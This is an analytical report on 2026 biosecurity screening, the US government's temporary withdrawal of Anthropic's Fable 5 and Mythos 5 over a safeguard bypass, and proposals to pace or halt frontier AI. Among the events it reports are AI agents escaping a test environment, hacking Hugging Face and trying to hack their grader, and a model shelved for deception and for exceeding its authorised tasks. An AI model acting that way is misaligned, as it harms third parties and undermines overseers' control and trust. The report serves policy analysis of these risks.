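The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and new machines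 must block any job that an approved system hasn't cleared. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could change it. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall points out that it also leaves out the many synthesis machines already in use. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes it but doubts whether NIST will get the money for so much work in so little time.

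Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leading scientists in calling for such a law. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that they fear AI will give more people the knowledge to make biological weapons and consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive safeguards.

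Britain and the European Union were also moving toward compulsory screening, but neither had a mandate in force when IFP reviewed their plans in June 2026. Britain had named it a priority, and the EU had included it in its proposed Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens regulation. China has about a third of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, more than any other country, so Western laws alone would leave a large gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy. IFP found at least one German supplier that had already bought a better screening system because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

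## The 18-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers because a few might misuse the product. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic went further with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to a short list of organisations. Over the next three months, Anthropic opened its newest models to the general public, the US government forced it to cut off all access, and the public then regained access.

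The main worry was hacking. Most software contains flaws that let attackers break in, and finding them used to take rare expertise. Mythos Preview could find and exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. But defenders need the same ability, because they can't fix a flaw until they know about it.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who could use the newest models | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
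| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to chosen organisations | About 50 organisations, and about 200 by June | Up to $104m in free use and donations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to partners only | Anyone, but a weaker model answers some requests | No figure |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models | Nobody | No figure |
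| 26 June | The department allows limited use of Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations | No figure |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Anyone, from 1 July, with stricter safeguards | No figure |

### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April programme of that name started with eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

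The restriction was supposed to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Like a moratorium, the programme would therefore help only if the partners used the time well.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Open-source maintainers moved more slowly. They had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to slow down. The count of 75 was early and probably too low, because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw and don't always announce the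 fix. Still, a head start helps less if people can't fix flaws as fast as the model finds them.

The restriction disadvantaged everyone who wasn't on the list. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, so the 200 it had admitted by June were at most about one in a thousand of those who needed them. The others got some of the benefit, because a repair to Linux or a web browser protects everybody who installs it. Nobody has published an estimate of what they lost, or of what Anthropic gave up by not selling its best model to the public for nine weeks.

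### The public version

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that requests about cybersecurity and biology would go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only trusted Glasswing partners could use it.

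A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a public release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, and its own teams and outside testers, including the US government, had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around them. The short time between Anthropic's statement and the release makes the government's doubts easier to understand.

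The classifiers are deliberately set to allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they block many harmless ones. A programmer with a legitimate security problem may get the weaker model's answer. Companies also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, as *Behold Mythos!* explains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions this rule as one of several reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. There is no estimate of how much business Anthropic lost because of it.

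### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, which turned a restriction on foreigners into a temporary prohibition. If Anthropic had already been checking nationality, Americans could have kept their access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks.

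Officials feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking as if it were Mythos. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said in ANI's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* that a trusted partner had reported a bypass. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, according to Sacks, and the government then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was dangerous.

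CNN's Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the partner was Amazon. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the order came abruptly, that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law, with clear rules and based on technical facts.

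Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique to Mythos. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the risk from this particular bypass, because an attacker could use another model. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report, also thought it showed ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*.

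The government's better argument was that someone might find a worse bypass next. No tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic thought someone eventually would. The company replied that no developer can make a model impossible to bypass, so withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. That would be true if the government had insisted on a model that was impossible to bypass, but eighteen days later it accepted a much lower standard.

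Some people suspected a political motive. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left" company, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. The feud may well have made officials less patient, but it can't be the whole explanation, because within two weeks the administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model.

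### How the ban ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the permission covered more than 100 American companies and institutions. The general public still had neither model. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by then, and some foreign and American partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

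Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did find the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to withdraw the model for everyone while Anthropic improved them.

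Anthropic also made four commitments:

- Government testers get early access to any model that makes a large advance in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- Anthropic quickly tells the government about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It supplies staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

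Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to require licences again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The result is something like an informal licence for one company. It stops much less activity than the ban did, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's demand for statutory rules that apply equally to every developer.

In October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three tiers of access, and security professionals now apply for the tier that fits their work. The tiers resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but they classify people rather than experiments.

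### What the withdrawal cost

Nobody has published the total cost of the withdrawal, but Anthropic's accounts provide a rough ceiling for its own immediate loss. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $3.3 billion every 18 days from all its products. Its lost sales were probably far lower, because only two models were withdrawn, both released three days before the order, and its older models kept running.

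The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to measure the longer-term damage by comparing its forecasts from before and after the order. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), it left expected revenue almost unchanged but cut the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the ban ended. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, earlier than FutureSearch had forecast. The company still warned investors in its prospectus that the government might do something similar again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

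For most customers, the loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next-best model. *Behold Mythos!* cites a ranking in which Fable 5 was only four points ahead of Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The loss of trust may matter more. Anthropic reportedly has over 300,000 business customers, and those outside the United States learned that the US government could cut them off without warning or appeal. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken this possibility seriously. Some customers may now pay more or accept weaker models to depend less on American companies, but no one has measured these losses.

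Software defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. More than 100 security executives and experts warned the administration that its limits on the model could weaken American defences, but there is no figure for how many attacks the model might have prevented. The delay probably mattered least to open-source projects, which already had more reported flaws than they could fix. Companies that used Mythos 5 to write fixes for their own code may have lost more. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

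Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, or about $25 billion in 18 days. If the withdrawal cost $3.3 billion, it broke even only if it prevented a rise of roughly 13% in cybercrime costs over that period. If it cost a tenth as much, preventing a rise of roughly 1.3% would have been enough. A bypass that offered nothing new could not plausibly have caused either increase, but a universal bypass could have.

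### Can a government stop a model?

FutureSearch concludes that the order proved the US government can switch off a company's best model. That is plainly true of these two models. Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled or rented, so it could cut off every user at once, and no inspector had to search for copies. It obeyed even though it thought the order was wrong.

However, the order could not remove the same abilities from the rest of the world. An American directive doesn't bind Kimi's Chinese developer, and people can keep running a model they have already downloaded on their own computers. Some people now propose slowing the development of new models, which is much harder than stopping one product because a company can keep training a model it isn't allowed to sell.

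### OpenAI's restricted and shelved models

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 in late June as a preview for government-approved partners, then released it generally in July. OpenAI said that this shouldn't become "the long-term default". Customers had to wait a few weeks for a model they had never used, which is less disruptive than losing a tool they have built into their work. This is the early, easy kind of control that Collingridge described. As with Anthropic's ban, though, there was no published test for who counted as a trusted partner, and there is no public figure for the cost.

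In September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems were deception and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. Limiting access to trusted customers offers much less protection against these problems, since even an honest customer can't rely on a model that deceives its users. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers seem to have waited only a month or two longer for an upgrade. The company has not said what the delay cost.

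## Proposals to slow frontier AI and what they would cost

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI without stopping it. To do this, the US government would have to restrict work inside companies before there is any product to withdraw. In the summer of 2026, many of the people who do that work asked the government to prepare for pacing.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. Because competition makes it hard for a company or a country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort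 to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On the day of the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

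The signatories asked for a way to slow AI later, without asking anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this is partly why so many people signed. Someone who thinks it is too early to slow AI can still want the ability to do it later. Meeting the request would also help with Collingridge's dilemma, because the means of control would be in place early.

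### Why Amodei changed his mind

Six months earlier, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a way to make them stop. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. Democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

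In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

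These reasons make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't resolve his January objections about rivals and enforcement. His position has also changed less than it first appears. He still wants to keep advanced chips from China, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His view of what extra time would achieve has changed more. When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, he thought the models of the day were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

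Amodei's September plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first on its own. In that step, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company can remove sensitive information. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress. They would need an exemption from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, governments would negotiate with authoritarian states, perhaps on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to the SALT agreements on American and Soviet missiles and said it was at the very edge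 of what is possible.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the government could block a model that passes a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

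Nobody has estimated the cost of Anthropic's delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise isn't good evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider had seen the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Embedded evaluators could help if they have enough access. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have so far not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

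Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leading company can gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough and so wants a law, but someone still has to decide what the law would require.

### Four ways to slow a company down

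About a week after the employees' letter, a group of forecasters proposed four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Three options would restrict either how companies use compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI) or which models they use for research. The fourth would restrict risk directly. Independent auditors with extensive access inside each company would carry out inspections.

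| Option | Example of the rule | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of compute serves customers, and 25% goes to published safety research | What the compute is doing, whether the customers are real outsiders, and what the company publishes |
| Lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | What the company's models are working on, and whether it counts as AI research |
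| Risk cap | Each company may create at most a 1% existential risk per month | Almost everything, including unreleased models, training plans and safety incidents |

The pause is the simplest proposal, and the forecasters think the US government could impose it with almost no preparation. Companies would keep their income from customers. But they could stockpile training data to use after the pause ends, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Safety research that needs a lot of compute would also stop. The forecasters therefore see the pause as a stopgap.

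Minimum shares would leave about 5% of compute for making models more capable. A company could cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models and send the data back, so the rule would also have to forbid buying such data. The safety share is harder to police, because a lot of research improves both safety and capability. The forecasters would therefore make companies publish their safety research, so that a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would be funding research that also benefited its competitors. But researchers might then avoid experimenting on the company's real code, which would make their findings less useful. The forecasters would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rule seemed to be working.

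The lag would slow companies most when AI is improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should expect little slowdown. The lag would also give the public access to a model before the company used it to build the next one, and delay when an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor. But an auditor would have to decide whether each task counted as AI research. If the rule exempted safety work, companies would have a reason to describe other work as safety research.

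The forecasters like the risk cap best. Under it, a company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was less efficient. However, the cap would depend on the judgement of assessors, whom companies would try to influence. A government could also use the cap to punish a company it disliked, which is easy to imagine after the suspicions about the Fable 5 order. Companies might also neglect research that is useful only in the long run, because assessors would judge them on near-term risk. Nobody yet produces the numerical assessments the cap requires.

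A cap of 1% a month is very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each add a 1% risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40% in 17 months. The forecasters use 40% as their example of the risk that would remain under a cap, compared with 75% at full speed.

They accept so much remaining risk because of competition with China. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. By that estimate, the United States could delay for about a year on its own without losing its lead, while an agreement with China might allow a much longer delay. They add that the United States could also lose its lead by racing ahead, because American companies can't yet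 protect their models from theft by a foreign government.

### The risk ceiling and the deadline

A government that slows AI in this way promises to keep the danger below a certain level and not to let a rival overtake it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it can keep both promises. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

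The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Running a capable model is dangerous for as long as people use it, and training a stronger one adds a separate danger at each step up in capability. Safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing models, reduces the whole hazard:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−safety knowledge)

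Each time safety knowledge grows by 0.69, the hazard halves. Knowledge gained early keeps protecting people from later, stronger models. Slowing down does not by itself make each step up less dangerous, and it adds months of running dangerous models. Slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to gain enough safety knowledge.

At full speed, a company gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The monthly risk rises from about 0.5% to about 70% by the end, because the models become more powerful and improve faster. Three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

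The model caps the hazard at about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. It also allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late, because a rival could overtake at any stage. Development can therefore take at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the danger of just running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling. Safety researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. That fits into 30 months, but the margin is smaller than it seems because the company also needs compute to develop the models. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can satisfy both promises.

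Gan then describes a policy that can keep them. For the first year, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its full-speed development schedule a year late. Compute quadruples in a year, so the development that once took 50% of the company's compute now takes 12.5%. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until the 30 months are over. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

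If the government has good evidence that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a less demanding version of the proposal is enough. The company does only safety research for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to development, 40% to safety and 39% to customers.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research needed | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
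|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | 75% | None | None |
| One year of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% | All | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then compute shared with customers | The assumed level | 8% | About half | 4.1% |

The 8% risk in the middle row applies if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed. If research is as productive as assumed, the same policy leaves a 2% risk. The policy under which customers lose fewer services has no such margin. The government needs that margin when it doesn't know how well safety research works, and good evidence on this would save customers about 9% of five years of services.

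The five-year losses look small because AI services grow so fast. In the model, five years of services at full speed are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two years. A 13% loss over five years is therefore almost twice the value of all the services customers would have received in the first two years. A company with no customers for 30 months would also need outside funding to pay its bills.

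### If safety research disappoints

The same model shows how slowing down can backfire. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. Minimum shares of compute then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models and get no extra protection. The lag raises it by 16.8 points, since it causes most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous. (Gan sets the lag at 21 months instead of nine, so that each rule uses the full year of delay.)

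A one-year pause at the start, by contrast, lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. The early models aren't very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. This result depends heavily on the assumption that going twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger of advancing. If moving faster also makes each step riskier, a pause could raise the risk by letting companies build up unused compute and then rush.

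Under a risk cap, disappointing safety research lengthens the delay instead of raising the risk, because the company has to wait until its models are safe enough. Suppose the company follows a simple rule and slows down whenever the hazard reaches Gan's ceiling. The delay is then 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that expected to lose its lead after 12 months would probably abandon the cap long before the delay ended.

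Gan also tries each rule under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The risk cap lowers it by as much as 74 points but raises it by as much as 24, and the lag lowers it by as much as 36 but raises it by as much as 12. These results count against the forecasters' preference for the cap. The forecasters dislike fixed shares of compute because most of the delay comes early, and they expect extra time to be more valuable later, when smarter AI can help with safety work. Gan agrees that later delay can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, but nobody knows whether they will. In the main scenario they don't, and knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

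### How much depends on judgement

The inputs to these calculations are mostly forecasters' judgments. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the one-year deadline all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The productivity of safety research also comes from it, indirectly. The forecasters suggested that a risk cap could lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan calculated that for a year's pause to have that effect, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The model can't be evidence that safety research works, because it starts from the forecasters' belief that it does.

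Other forecasters see much less danger. Gan cites the group Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers typically answered 5% to 10%. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, these lower estimates don't change how productive safety research has to be.

The length of the deadline matters more. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With only six months to spare, development could take at most 24 months instead of 30. Safety research would then have to be at least 72% as productive as assumed for any rule to meet both promises.

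The services lost to a delay can be roughly compared with the lives at stake, though Gan doesn't do this. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. In Gan's scenario the risk falls by 67 points, so the delay would be worthwhile even if the true reduction were a hundred times smaller. This assumes that losing control of AI would kill everyone, which is not certain, and that no rival would use the year to build the same dangerous system.

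### Slowing the spread of AI instead

Governments could also let companies improve AI as fast as they like but limit how quickly other businesses adopt it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it might cause a disaster. Some businesses that adopt it can't easily switch back to the old one. The longer people go without seeing a disaster, the more confident they can be that the technology is safe.

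The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If a more productive technology would also do more damage, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Without regulation, businesses adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might cause.

A tax on using the technology helps, but taxing every sector at the same rate isn't enough, because a rate high enough to prevent dangerous uses would also discourage harmless ones. A temporary ban in only the riskiest sectors avoids this by letting other sectors keep using the technology. Such a ban works much like the graded laboratory rules for recombinant DNA.

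Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger by waiting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the economist Joshua Gans's finding that faster adoption is generally better if people instead learn by using the technology. Sector bans also work only against harms that depend on where people use AI. A ban on AI in hospitals or banks would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's tests.

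### Safety without delay

The AI governance researchers Winter and Bullock argue that some useful measures need not slow progress. Several of the preparations in the pacing proposals are measures of this kind. Companies can tell outside evaluators how they divide their compute and what has gone wrong in their tests. Governments can choose and vet auditors in advance, and pay for tools that check what a data centre is doing. These measures have compliance costs, and companies worry about exposing their secrets, but none of them requires delaying a model.

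Such preparations don't make a model safer by themselves. Gan's companion paper considers a measure that might. The company would take extra compute for safety research from customers and not from development, so new models would still arrive on time. If the company did most of the extra safety work early, a 75% risk of catastrophe would fall to 51%, and a 25% risk would fall to 14%. Customers would lose 11.5% of their expected services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

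That is less than a quarter of what customers lose over two years under the cheaper of the two strict policies, and this option reduces risk by about a third as much. A government that doubts the forecasters' 75% figure, or fears losing its lead, could reasonably start with this option.

But the measure that avoids delay doesn't always harm customers least. Taking compute from development delays better models, while taking it from customers makes current services worse. Gan finds that taking it from development harms customers less when development uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. At one leading AI company, at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Customers of a company like that might lose less if new models came a little later.

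## Proposals to halt advanced AI

Under pacing, companies would keep improving AI, but more slowly. Other people want governments to stop companies from improving AI until researchers know how to control the resulting systems. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Since late 2025, researchers, forecasters and politicians have proposed four designs for a halt. All four would stop companies from training more powerful models for a time, but they differ widely in how much people could still use AI.

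### A treaty on training and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 four of its researchers drafted a treaty to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how many calculations anyone may use to train a model:

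- Up to 10²² calculations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model at all.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the upper limit to train V3, which was close to the best models of mid-2025. People could keep using older models that exceed the limit but could not retrain them heavily. The coalition could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

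Inspectors would enforce the limits by watching chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10²² calculations, so they would take almost two years to reach the forbidden level.

The treaty would also forbid research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think a halt would fail without them. The number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to check that the research had stopped. Scher and colleagues think these checks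 are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The halt would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI. That could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would miss out on useful AI in the meantime, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

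Their draft would not restrict most uses of existing models, because they judged the models of 2025 safe enough to run. They warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. AI may already be able to do this. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict more of today's uses than the draft does.

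### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed limiting what chips can do. As they explain in Mint, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but could still make chips that run approved ones. One way to make a chip that runs a model but can't train one is to build the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, permanently into the chip. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

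Governments could enforce the rule at a few points in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm for the machines' mirrors. As factories produced more chips of the new kind, owners would retire the old ones. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

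Businesses would keep the AI they already use, and it could get faster and cheaper to run. The professors also suggest internationally run centres where scientists could use the older kind of chip for declared research. But a model built into a chip is hard to repair, so if someone found a serious way to bypass its safeguards, as Amazon did with Fable 5, the owner would have to rely on outside filters or replace the chip.

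### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about what its forecasters think governments should do. In it, the United States and China declare all their computing power, stop all new training, and negotiate. They resume training in the early 2030s under joint rules. Companies still build and sell models but must share their training methods, and the two countries together raise the limit on how capable models may be. In the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the best human experts, the countries stop again and use these models to study how to control stronger ones. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

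The forecasters expect even this slower schedule to bring enormous benefits. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. These are forecasts, and if AI turns out to be less productive than expected, the benefits preserved by Plan A will be smaller.

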